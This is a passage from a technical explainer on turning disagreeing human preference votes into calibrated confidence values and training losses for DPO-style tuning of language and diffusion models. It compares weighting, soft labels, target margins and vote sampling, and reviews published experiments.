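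Sampling error doesn't explain the gap for 2-1 votes. The four trials on a pair share votes, so the developer should estimate the error by resampling whole pairs rather than single trials. This gives 95% ranges of about 0.85 to 0.88 after a 3-0 vote and 0.51 to 0.60 after a 2-1 vote. The developer should lower the value for 2-1 votes to 0.55.

A gap between the two groups can appear even when every pair is equally contested. If every pair had $p = 0.7$, the hidden vote would agree with a 3-0 majority 67% of the time and with a 2-1 majority 58% of the time, because the 2-1 majority more often picks the less popular output. The gap is wider when $p$ varies between pairs. In the invented data it is 32 points, but it would be 11 points if every pair split the pool 83 to 17.

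With real MultiPref votes, a developer also has to decide how to handle ties and the two kinds of rater. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* converts the votes into shares that can be as low as 0.25 for the more popular answer, which is only possible if other raters declared a tie. A developer can count a hidden tie as half an agreement, as long as the confidence value treats ties the same way. Each pair is rated by two experts and two crowdworkers, so reporting results separately for hidden experts and hidden crowdworkers would show whether the confidence value predicts one group's votes better than the other's.

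### Many votes on a random sample

A fourth vote tests averages across pairs, but it can't show how contested any one pair is. To measure that, a developer needs many votes on each pair in a smaller set.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of chatbot answers to open-ended prompts. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over the available choices. The standard error of a vote share is at most 0.10 with 25 votes, compared with 0.29 with three. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of how reliably raters' labels reveal polarization, finds little improvement beyond about 20 raters per item.

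The sample has to include unanimous pairs in their natural proportion. New raters, drawn independently from the whole pool, have to label it, and the developer should leave the original three votes out of the new count. Otherwise, the same lucky or careless votes would appear in both of the counts being compared.

At the earlier price of 40 cents a vote, collecting 20 new votes on each of 200 pairs costs $1,600, compared with $12,000 for three votes on each of 10,000 pairs. The developer can use this sample to estimate how many unanimous labels are wrong and how many split votes came from pairs with a clear favourite. They can also check whether the Beta distribution fits the spread of the 200 vote shares, after allowing for the sampling error in 20 votes.

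If the developer only wants the average agreement rate, one new vote on each of 4,000 pairs gives a more precise estimate for the same money than 20 votes on each of 200 pairs. For pairs with unanimous votes in a dataset like the research reports, the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.6.

The number of pairs needed depends on what is being checked. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for its test of whether a language model can stand in for human raters. The pass-or-fail result was usually stable by 100 items, but the underlying statistic kept changing as more were added, and it took longer to settle in datasets where people agreed less. For a calibration check, 100 pairs could reveal a confidence value that is off by 20 points but not one that is off by 5.

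### Plotting calibration

The developer can also use the new votes to make a calibration plot. This involves grouping pairs by confidence value and plotting the share of new votes that agree with the original majority in each group against the group's average confidence value. The values are calibrated where points lie on the diagonal and too high where points fall below it.

Values based only on three votes give two points on the plot, one for 3–0 votes and one for 2–1 votes. Methods that use raters' records or the strength of their preferences give many values, so the developer might group pairs into bands such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. A band with 100 new votes on 100 different pairs has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so small departures from the diagonal could be due to chance.

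The comparison has to use individual votes. Software for classifiers often measures calibration against majority labels, which penalizes a model for predicting 0.62 when 62% of people chose an answer. In Kohli's experiments, networks trained on hard labels had a lower average calibration error than those trained on soft labels when measured against majority labels (0.036 versus 0.098), but a higher one when measured against the full distribution of human labels (0.090 versus 0.031).

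Good calibration alone doesn't make a confidence value useful. In the invented example, the hidden vote agreed with the majority 73% of the time overall. Giving every pair a value of 0.73 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not separate contested pairs from clear ones. The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence value and the outcome, counted as 1 if the new vote agrees and 0 if not. For groups of pairs that share a value, it breaks down into

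$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g w_g (f_g - a_g)^2 \;-\; \sum_g w_g (a_g - \bar a)^2 \;+\; \bar a(1-\bar a),$$

where $w_g$ is the share of trials in group $g$, $f_g$ its confidence value, $a_g$ its observed agreement rate and $\bar a$ the overall rate. The first term is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, is larger when the groups differ more in how often new raters agree. The third depends only on the overall rate.

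In the invented example, predicting 0.73 for every pair gives a Brier score of 0.196. Distinguishing 3-0 from 2-1 votes, and using their observed rates of 0.87 and 0.55, lowers the score for predicting one more vote by 12%, to 0.172. The Beta values of 0.85 and 0.62 give 0.174, so the miscalibrated value for split votes raises the score only slightly.

In Kohli's decomposition, label smoothing cut the calibration term from 0.033 to 0.012 but left resolution almost unchanged (0.160 to 0.161). Soft labels from 100 raters improved both, to 0.005 for calibration and 0.171 for resolution.

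### Human disagreement and model uncertainty

More votes cost money, so a developer might hope that a trained model will give uncertain predictions on the same examples that divide people. Two 2026 studies of image classification tested this.

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight networks to recognize objects in small photographs and eight to recognize facial expressions, using one label per training image. The object test set had about 51 human votes per image, and the expression test set had up to 10. The correlation between a network's uncertainty and the entropy of the human votes ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 for objects and from 0.41 to 0.55 for expressions.

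They also report that all eight networks agreed while people disagreed on 50.4% of the object images and 33.5% of the expression images. These figures overstate the problem because one dissenting vote among 51 counts as disagreement. If every rater misclicked 1% of the time and agreed otherwise, 40% of the images would have at least one dissent. The correlations are better evidence because they reflect the amount of disagreement. The result of a confidence cutoff is also better evidence. On expression images where the networks' average confidence exceeded 0.95, the average human entropy was still 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.247 for all the images.

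Singh and Pakrashi attribute the mismatch to hard labels, which give a network no information about ambiguity, but they didn't train on soft labels for comparison. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) made that comparison in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They had 480 people judge images of digits, with an average of six people per image. Each person answered yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9.

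On ordinary handwritten digits, networks trained on the resulting soft labels were less confident where more people had been unsure, with correlations of −0.62 to −0.71. With majority labels from the same people, the correlations were −0.34 to −0.47. On a second set of deliberately ambiguous digits, the correlation for one network was −0.72 when it was trained on human soft labels and −0.10 when it was trained on probabilities from another model. The correlations were measured during training, so part of the effect may come from networks reproducing their training labels.

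Results on new images are harder to explain in that way. Soft labels reduced the distance between the strongest network's predictions and the human distribution from 1.66 to 0.67 on handwritten digits that people had read differently, but hardly changed it on digits that everyone had read the same way. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that about six good labels per image are enough to improve calibration. But each person could mark several digits as possible, so six of their labels contain more information than six votes that each pick one digit. The entropy of the labels that Collins and colleagues built from stated probabilities correlated at 0.60 with the entropy of 51 ordinary votes.

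Kohli found a similar pattern in text when he trained a network on labels from 80 people and compared its predictions with labels from 20 others. The entropy of the predictions correlated with the entropy of those 20 people's labels at 0.58 after training on soft labels and at 0.43 after training on hard labels.

Preference data give more reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small margin between a reward model's scores for two answers identifies pairs on which raters had strong opposing preferences. They measured how often a contested pair had a smaller margin than an uncontested one; guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including those trained on every individual vote. Each test set had only 500 pairs, so scores slightly below 0.5 may be due to chance, but none of the models did better than guessing.

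The margins were smaller when raters were indifferent. A model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its higher-scored answer an average probability of 0.79 on pairs with clear agreement and 0.66 on pairs that most raters had called a tie. A model that gives each answer a single score can't represent firm disagreement separately from indifference.

Jiang and colleagues found that scores from reward models and language-model judges matched average human ratings less well on pairs with high disagreement. Part of that drop is probably statistical, because the average rated difference between two answers tends to be near zero when raters disagree, and a correlation falls when the quantity being predicted varies less.

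Given the image results, a developer can't assume that a model trained on hard preference labels will be uncertain where people disagree. The number of labels needed and the size of the correlations are much less likely to carry over to preference data. A blurred digit is ambiguous because of something visible in the image, whereas people may disagree about two clear answers to the inflation prompt because they want different things from an explanation. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against applying their results to natural images or language. A developer who wants a model to supply confidence values for pairs without enough votes should first test its predictions against new human votes, using the same calibration plot.

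## Putting the confidence value into the training loss

A confidence value affects the generator only through the training loss. A developer can use it to drop pairs the raters split on, give them less weight, replace hard labels with soft ones, set a different target margin for each pair, or decide how often each output counts as the winner. All of these give a 2-1 vote less influence than a 3-0 vote, or none at all, but their effects differ once the margin has grown.

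The examples below use the Beta values for $c = 1$, so the confidence value $\hat p$ is 0.8 for a 3-0 vote and 0.6 for a 2-1 vote. Let $y_1$ be the majority's choice, $y_2$ the other output, and $m$ the margin between their scores. The push on a pair is $-d\mathcal{L}/dm$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the pair's loss. A training step widens the margin if the push is positive and narrows it if negative. For ordinary DPO with a hard label, the push is the weight from the first section, $1-\sigma(m)$, which starts at 0.5 and never reaches zero. The same formulas apply to a reward model if $m$ is the difference between its two scores.

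### Dropping split pairs or giving them less weight

Filtering and weighting both multiply the hard-label loss by a number $w$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -\,w \log \sigma(m), \qquad \text{push} = w\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big).$$

A filter sets $w$ to 1 for a 3-0 vote and 0 for a 2-1 vote. A pair with a 2-1 vote then contributes no gradient, and its margin depends on what the generator learns from other pairs.

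In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for filtering. They compare the hard-label loss with the loss averaged over the whole pool, $-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$. The two differ by $(1-p)\,m$. At the same margin, this gap is twice as large for a pair with $p = 0.6$ as for one with $p = 0.8$, and the squared gap is four times as large. They conclude that reward models learn best from pairs with high and similar values of $p$.

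This argument holds only if the labels stay hard, since a soft label equal to $p$ would close the gap without discarding any pairs. Lin and colleagues also filter by differences in a first reward model's scores, not by votes. In the tests on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 described earlier, such differences identified strongly contested pairs no better than chance.

Weighting keeps the split pairs but reduces their push. Huang and colleagues multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight based on $1-H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the reliability-weighted votes. With the unscaled weights of 1 and 0.08 given earlier, the push starts at 0.5 for a 3-0 vote and 0.04 for a 2-1 vote. An extra parameter controls how much the weights differ. They leave ties out of the entropy because a tie usually expresses indifference rather than opposition. A pair with one vote for A and two ties therefore gets the same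 full weight as a pair with three votes for A, although they may already have removed many such pairs when they dropped probable ties.

Repeating a pair has nearly the same effect as raising its weight. *RA-DPO* (2026), a method for training models to detect sexism, includes a pair twice if at least five sixths of its raters agreed. This duplicated 3,448 of the 5,536 pairs, giving 8,984 training rows. With panels of three, the same rule would duplicate only unanimous pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also weights pairs without dropping any, but takes its confidence values from a small language model trained on human preferences.

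A lower weight slows training on a pair but doesn't change where training is heading. If the margin of a single pair could move freely, it would grow at the rate $w/(1+e^m)$. Starting from zero, after training time $t$ it would satisfy

$$m + e^m - 1 = w\,t.$$

The weight only multiplies the time a pair takes to reach a given margin. A split pair with a weight of 0.08 takes about twelve times as long as a unanimous pair, but its margin also grows without limit.

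In practice, training stops after a few passes and all pairs share the generator's parameters. Weights can then matter a great deal, because they determine which pair has more influence when two pull the generator in opposite directions.

### Soft labels and the best margin

A soft label includes both outputs in the loss. The vote-based version of DPO by Cho and colleagues, called VDPO, uses the Beta mean as the label:

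$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VDPO}} = -\,\hat p \log \sigma(m) \;-\; (1-\hat p)\log \sigma(-m), \qquad \text{push} = \hat p - \sigma(m).$$

The push is zero when $\sigma(m) = \hat p$, so the best margin is

$$m^* = \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

The best margin is 1.39 for a 3-0 vote and 0.41 for a 2-1 vote. Each pair has only one best margin, because the push always falls as the margin grows. Training widens a margin that is below this value and narrows one that is above it. With the raw vote share as the label, the best margin for the 2-1 pair is the 0.69 found earlier, but the 3-0 pair has no finite best margin because its label is 1.

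A margin of $m$ means that tuning has raised the generator's odds of producing $y_1$ over $y_2$ by a factor of $e^{m/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best margins correspond to a factor of about a million for a 3-0 vote and 58 for a 2-1 vote. The factor of a million is less extreme than it seems, because small changes in the probability of each word multiply across the hundreds of words in a long answer.

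Suppose other pairs have already taught the generator to prefer simple explanations, and the inflation pair has a margin of 2. A weighted hard label still pushes this margin up slightly, while the soft label of 0.6 pushes it down with a strength of 0.28. The downward push corrects an exaggerated preference if four in ten people really do want the longer answer, but it undoes correct learning if the dissenting rater clicked the wrong button.

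### Constant smoothing and random flips

In 2023, Mitchell proposed a version of DPO that gives every pair the same soft label, $1-\varepsilon$. This method, conservative DPO, is label smoothing applied to preference pairs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best margin is $\log 9 = 2.20$ for every pair, whether the vote was 3-0 or 2-1. Conservative DPO therefore prevents unlimited margins but ignores the votes. (Some later papers also use the name for a loss with a different soft label on each pair, which has the same form as VDPO.)

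Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the same assumption as conservative DPO, that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are randomly reversed. Their loss estimates what ordinary DPO would have given with the original labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This loss, averaged over the random reversals, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The method needs the true value of $\varepsilon$, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation.

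Robust DPO subtracts the loss for the reversed label, whereas conservative DPO adds it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the push of robust DPO starts at 0.625 and never falls below 0.125, so the margin keeps growing even on pairs that the generator already orders correctly. Conservative DPO stops at a margin of 2.20 when the chance of dissent is 10%. Robust DPO instead corrects for that dissent, aiming for the margin that clean labels would have produced. This correction makes sense if raters dissent by mistake, but not if they dissent because their tastes differ.

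A developer could also set $\varepsilon$ separately for each pair. Cho and colleagues note that their method can be seen as estimating this noise level from the votes. For a 2-1 vote, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.4. The robust loss would then be divided by 0.2, and its initial gradient with respect to the reward margin would have a size of 2.5, five times that of ordinary DPO. Estimating the clean-label loss from such unreliable labels makes the training steps very noisy, so robust DPO is a poor choice for reducing the influence of split votes.

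### VIPO and the geometric-averaged loss

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logarithm with a squared distance from a fixed target. Cho and colleagues make the target depend on the votes and call the result VIPO. Let $h = m/\beta$ be the margin before multiplication by $\beta$. In IPO's original notation, the vote-based loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIPO}} = \left(h - \frac{2\hat p - 1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

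(Cho and colleagues' printed formula replaces $h$ with a score that already contains $\beta$, which changes the scale of the target.) The best value of $m$ is $\hat p - 0.5$, or 0.3 for a 3-0 vote and 0.1 for a 2-1 vote. With $\beta = 0.1$, the generator's odds of producing $y_1$ over $y_2$ rise by factors of about 20 and 2.7, much less than under VDPO. VIPO's target is also finite for a label of 1, so it can safely use raw vote shares.

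*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, by Furuta and colleagues, uses the soft label in another way. It replaces the probability of the preferred output with a mixture, $\pi(y_1)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_2)^{1-\hat p}$, and the probability of the rejected output with the same mixture with the exponents swapped. Taking logarithms and subtracting multiplies the margin by $2\hat p - 1$:

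$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,m\big), \qquad \text{push} = (2\hat p-1)\,\sigma\big(-(2\hat p-1)\,m\big).$$

The factor is 0.6 for a 3-0 vote and 0.2 for a 2-1 vote. At $\hat p = 0.5$, the factor is zero, so the pair has no influence.

When training begins, all three losses push a 3-0 pair three times as hard as a 2-1 pair. They behave very differently later on, as the push on a 2-1 pair shows:

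| Margin | Ordinary DPO | DPO with a weight of 0.2 | VDPO | VIPO | Geometric-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.31 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.28 | −1.90 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.004 | −0.38 | −3.90 | 0.06 |

(The VIPO values are multiplied by $\beta^2/2$ so that they start on the same scale as VDPO and the geometric-averaged loss.)

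Training with VDPO or VIPO reduces the margin once it is too large. VIPO's gradient with respect to the margin grows in proportion to the error, whereas the magnitude of VDPO's never exceeds 1. The geometric-averaged loss always increases the margin, and its gradient shrinks so slowly that it is larger than ordinary DPO's above a margin of about 2.5. Above about 3.5, its gradient is larger for a 2-1 pair than for a 3-0 pair.

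This happens because $2\hat p - 1$ sits inside the logistic function, where it acts like a smaller $\beta$ for that pair. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that giving each pair its own $\beta$ is not equivalent to weighting its loss. A weight scales the push by the same factor at every margin, while a smaller $\beta$ also stretches the logistic curve, so the push fades more slowly as the margin grows. The paper sets each pair's $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.3, based on language models' judgments of how large and how certain the difference is. With an overall $\beta$ of 0.1, the geometric-averaged loss effectively uses 0.06 for a 3-0 vote and 0.02 for a 2-1 vote.

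Furuta and colleagues object that soft-label DPO forces two equally good outputs toward equal scores, which they consider an unnecessary change to the generator. They illustrate their objection with a toy problem that has 100 possible outputs, a linear reward and training data with two peaks. Soft-label DPO learned the preferences accurately, but the generator still produced most of its outputs near the low-reward peak. Ordinary DPO and the geometric-averaged loss shifted the generator's outputs toward high rewards.

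But the toy generator multiplies the data distribution by the exponential of the learned reward, with no adjustable $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ would have amplified the accurate rewards too, and could have moved the generator to the better peak. The example shows that accurate preferences need a suitable drift penalty, which is a weaker objection than the claim that soft labels teach the wrong thing.

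### Target margins that grow with confidence

A target margin $\gamma$ enters the loss as an amount that training subtracts from the actual margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = -\log \sigma(m-\gamma), \qquad \text{push} = \sigma(\gamma - m).$$

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) makes $\gamma$ larger when one output is much better than the other. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. In the paper's summarization experiment, the size of the difference comes from human ratings. With votes, a developer could set $\gamma = \log(\hat p/(1-\hat p))$, which is 1.39 for a 3-0 vote and 0.41 for a 2-1 vote.

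These are the best margins under VDPO, but here training doesn't stop when it reaches them. At $m = \gamma$ the push is still 0.5, and it remains positive however large the margin becomes. The 2-1 pair also starts with a push of 0.6, stronger than ordinary DPO's 0.5. A developer who wants split votes to count for less should give them a target of zero or below, and reserve positive targets for unanimous votes.

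Wang and colleagues compared using a target margin in the reward model loss with weighting that loss. They set the margin or weight to 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly raters preferred a response. If raters call one response much better (a strength of 3) and the model already scores it 3 points higher, the target-margin loss is 0.69 and the weighted loss is 0.15. If the model instead scores that response 3 points lower, the losses are 6.00 and 9.15. Weighting therefore puts more of the loss on serious mistakes.

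Wang and colleagues worry that a high loss on a correct prediction could move the model away from it. For that pair alone, the update can only widen a margin that already favors the right response, so any harm would have to come from its effect on other pairs. Their second argument is more relevant to votes. They expect weighting to resist rater errors better because errors are more common among slight preferences, which have low weights. The same reasoning applies to split votes, whose majority labels are less reliable. *HelpSteer3-Preference* kept the weighted loss for its own reward models.

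*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that weights, target margins and soft labels based on preference strength are all arbitrary. For example, a developer might assign probabilities of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 to four strengths without any model of how people choose between those strengths. This criticism is fair for hand-picked numbers, but a soft label from votes represents the probability that another rater agrees, which a developer can check against new votes. Weights and target margins based on the same votes have no such clear meaning, because a probability of 0.6 doesn't determine how much weight a pair deserves.

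Raters' stated strength of preference is a better basis for target margins than vote counts. If three raters each slightly prefer A, the vote is unanimous, but the target margin should be small.

### Training on the votes themselves

A developer can skip the confidence value and treat each vote as a separate hard label. For the inflation pair, that gives two labels for A and one for B. Their total loss is

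$$-2\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m) = 3\left[-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{3}\log\sigma(-m)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the soft-label loss with the vote share as the label. If every pair has three votes, the factor of 3 only changes the size of the training steps. If the number of votes varies, pairs with more votes get more weight unless the developer divides each pair's loss by its number of votes.

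Instead of using all three votes in each pass over the data, a developer can draw one at random. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that this has the same expected loss and gradient as a soft label. For a 2-1 vote, the pair has a hard label for A two thirds of the time and for B one third of the time. The push is then $1-\sigma(m)$ or $-\sigma(m)$, which averages

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sigma(m) = \tfrac{2}{3} - \sigma(m).$$

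The average push is the same as under the soft label, but individual steps have a variance of $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{9}$ around it. At a margin of zero, the average push is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.47. A 3-0 vote adds no randomness, since every draw gives the same label.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also describe a less random method, which shuffles the votes on each example once and then uses them in turn, one per pass. With three votes per example, three passes use each vote once. They tested both methods on image classification with 200 passes, enough to use each vote many times. Preference tuning often stops after a few passes, and after a single pass either method has used only one vote per pair, so the other raters' votes have had no effect.

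Training on raw votes also treats similar pairs differently from training on Beta values. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of pairs like the inflation pair, 90% of the pool prefers the simpler answer on each, and the generator can't tell the pairs apart. It can learn only one margin for all of them, which depends on their average label:

| Label | Average for the simpler answer | Best shared margin |
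|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.97 | 3.5 |
| Vote share | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Beta mean, $c = 1$ | 0.74 | 1.05 |

Only the vote share gives the right margin. If two imaginary votes are added to every pair, they remain the same fraction of the evidence however large the dataset grows. Adding them is still a sensible correction when the three real votes are all that is known about a pair.

A developer who expects the generator to learn mainly from patterns across pairs therefore has reason to choose a small $c$ or train on raw votes. If training runs long enough for the generator to memorize individual pairs, the developer has reason to choose a larger $c$, because a vote share of 1 lets the margin on every 3-0 pair grow without limit and the Beta mean prevents this.

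### The same changes for image generators

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to an image, and it generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Its probability of producing a particular image is too hard to calculate, so ordinary DPO doesn't work. Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023, which uses errors in predicting noise in place of that probability.

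For each training step, the method picks a noise level $t$ and adds random noise $\epsilon^w$ to the preferred image and $\epsilon^l$ to the rejected one, producing the noisy images $x_t^w$ and $x_t^l$. The prediction error of the generator on the preferred image is $e_\theta^w = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t)\|^2$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is its prediction of the noise. The errors $e_\theta^l$, $e_{\text{ref}}^w$ and $e_{\text{ref}}^l$ have the same form for the rejected image and the frozen reference model. With these abbreviations, the loss that Zhang, Liu and colleagues print becomes

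$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_t)\big], \qquad m_t = -\beta\, T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\Big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\text{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\text{ref}}^l)\Big].$$

$T$ is the number of noise steps, and $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is a weight that can vary with the noise level. $\beta$ again controls the drift from the reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs, the noise levels and the random noise. Both models also receive the prompt, which the formula leaves out.

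The quantity $m_t$ replaces the margin. It is positive if tuning has improved the generator's noise predictions more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. Suppose $\beta T\omega(\lambda_t)$ is 5,000, the error on the preferred image has fallen by 0.0001, and the error on the rejected image has risen by 0.0001. The bracket is then −0.0002, and $m_t$ is 1.

The confidence value enters in the same places as before:

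- A weight multiplies $\log\sigma(m_t)$.
- A soft label replaces it with $\hat p\log\sigma(m_t) + (1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-m_t)$.
- A target margin changes $m_t$ to $m_t - \gamma$.
- Geometric averaging changes $m_t$ to $(2\hat p - 1)\,m_t$.
- Sampling a vote decides which image takes the role of $w$ in that pass.

*DeDPO* (2026) rewrites Diffusion-DPO as a classifier with a label $z$, which is 1 if people preferred the second image and 0 otherwise. The loss doesn't require a hard label, so a developer can replace $z$ with a probability. In the image study in *The urban right to AI* (2026), raters expressed their preferences on a slider, and the researchers reduced the positions to two categories so that they could use DPO. A slider position is one person's strength of preference, so it would need converting before it could serve as a probability.

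*Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies geometric averaging to Diffusion-DPO. Its probabilities come from PickScore, a model that predicts which image people will prefer, rather than from votes. The method rescales PickScore's scores to a range of length 1 before converting score differences to probabilities, so no pair can have a confidence above $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Even the clearest pair therefore gets a lower value than the 0.8 for a 3-0 vote, though a constant multiplier can partly compensate by increasing the factor for every pair.

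Soft labels are only an approximation here. The loss for a 2-1 pair is lowest when $m_t$ equals 0.41 at every noise level and for every noise draw, which a real generator can't achieve exactly. The probability $\sigma(m_t)$ is also computed from noise-prediction errors at a single step rather than from the probability of the finished image.

A finite margin doesn't guarantee good images either. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) points out that Diffusion-DPO can widen the margin while the error on the preferred image rises. In the example above, $m_t$ would also be 1 if the error on the preferred image rose by 0.0001 and the error on the rejected image rose by 0.0003. The generator would then be worse at reproducing both images. A soft label limits how far the margin can grow in this way, but it doesn't control the two errors separately.

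### Choosing a loss for the cause of the split

If raters split because of careless mistakes, the majority label is usually right, and the main risk is learning from the few wrong labels. Lower weights suit this case because they reduce the influence of a split pair without shrinking a margin that the generator has learned from other pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues lower both the target margin and the weight of labels that seem to go against the majority. They identify these labels from the predictions of successive versions of the generator, so their method doesn't need vote counts, but it suppresses unusual tastes along with errors.

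If raters split because their tastes differ, a soft label records the share of people who prefer each output. Two nearly equal outputs can have the same soft label, but a developer may prefer geometric averaging for such a pair because it changes the generator little when the choice hardly matters. An underspecified prompt is harder to handle because no single margin is right for both readings of it. If the developer can't rewrite the prompt, dropping the pair is reasonable.

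None of these losses can represent groups of raters with different values once a developer has combined the votes into one number. Sampling is the most flexible approach because the developer can first choose a group and then draw a vote from it, which prevents the largest group from dominating.

| Use of the votes | Push at the start, 3-0 and 2-1 | Best margin, 3-0 and 2-1 | Causes of disagreement it suits |
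|---|---|---|---|
| Drop split pairs | 0.5 and 0 | No limit; no target | Underspecified prompts; slips, if pairs are plentiful |
| Weight the loss by $1-H$ | 0.5 and 0.04 | No limit for either | Slips |
| Soft label (VDPO) | 0.3 and 0.1 | 1.39 and 0.41 | Different tastes; nearly equal outputs |
| Geometric averaging | 0.3 and 0.1 | No limit for either | Nearly equal outputs |
| Target margin of 1.39 or 0.41 | 0.8 and 0.6 | No limit for either | Nearly equal outputs, if raters also state the strength of their preference |
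| Sample one vote per pass | 0.5 and 0.17 on average | No limit; 0.69 | Different tastes; different values between groups, if the votes record group membership |

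## What training experiments have found

Soft labels lower the average training target, which stops margins from growing without limit, and they lower the target more on some pairs than on others. Only the second effect depends on how raters voted on each pair. Constant smoothing has the first effect with just one vote per pair, so an experiment that compares soft labels only with hard ones can't show that the extra votes were worth collecting.

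### Reddit scores as votes

In 2024, Cho and colleagues tested their vote-based losses, VDPO and VIPO, on two small language models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B. Their main dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, pairs comments on the same Reddit post. They used each comment's score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one, as its vote count. Many pairs therefore have far more than three "votes", but the scores don't show disagreement about a single comment. A comment with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes has the same score as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes.

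After one pass over the data, GPT-4 Turbo compared each tuned model's answers with those of the same model before preference tuning. A win rate below 50% means that tuning made the model worse. These are the results on 805 general instructions from a set called AlpacaFarm:

| Training method | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.92% | 32.66% |
| Constant smoothing at 0.1 | 51.63% | 34.97% |
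| Constant smoothing at 0.3 | 49.61% | 52.12% |
| VDPO | 57.05% | 55.42% |
| IPO | 56.35% | 51.88% |
| VIPO | 56.49% | 51.69% |

On LLaMA 7B, VDPO beat ordinary DPO by 22.8 points, but constant smoothing at 0.3 gained 19.5 of those points without using the votes. The remaining 3.3 points are about 1.5 standard errors, so they could be due to chance. DPO had badly damaged this model, and most of VDPO's advantage probably came from preventing that damage.

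The Pythia results are better evidence for using the votes. Constant smoothing did worse than DPO at both strengths, and VDPO beat the better of the two smoothing settings by 5.4 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. But VDPO was only 1.1 points ahead of ordinary DPO. Cho and colleagues also didn't match the strength of the constant smoothing to VDPO's average label, so part of the 5.4 points may come from a difference in average smoothing strength.

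IPO already has a finite target for every pair, so comparing it with VIPO avoids the problem of unlimited margins. On these prompts the two were nearly equal for both models. VIPO did better on Reddit prompts, where it raised LLaMA's length-corrected win rate from 42.5% to 47.6%. But VIPO's targets are smaller on average than IPO's, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the votes either.

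Answer lengths suggest that the vote gaps influenced what the models learned. In the Reddit data, comments that won by a large margin were longer than those that won by a small one, and models trained with the vote-based losses gave longer answers than models trained with DPO and IPO. Both differences were reversed in a second dataset. Constant smoothing doesn't use the vote gaps, so it would not obviously produce this pattern, but Cho and colleagues don't report answer lengths for it.

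Differences of a few points between these models may also reflect variation between training runs. Cho and colleagues tried five values of $c$, the number of imaginary votes for each output, with Pythia. The win rate was 49.1% at $c = 0.3$ and 57.1% at $c = 1$. This change in $c$ hardly affects the labels of pairs with many votes. For example, a 101-9 vote gives a label of 0.92 at $c = 0.3$ and 0.91 at $c = 1$. Unless pairs with very low scores drove the result, two runs with almost the same labels differed by eight points. The reported standard errors of about 1.5 points are roughly what a sample of 805 prompts would produce, so they probably don't include variation between runs. They also chose $c = 1$ using the same AlpacaFarm prompts on which they report their results, which favours their method.

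The second dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized, has no human votes. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and Cho and colleagues used 2 to the power of the score as the answer's number of votes. At high scores, a one-point lead gives a label of about two thirds and a two-point lead gives 0.8. VDPO raised Pythia's win rate from 50.1% to 57.4% on prompts from the training set, and from 53.9% to 56.9% on AlpacaFarm. After correction for length, however, DPO led on AlpacaFarm, 58.1% to 56.6%. Cho and colleagues didn't test constant smoothing on this dataset.

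### Soft labels from a language model

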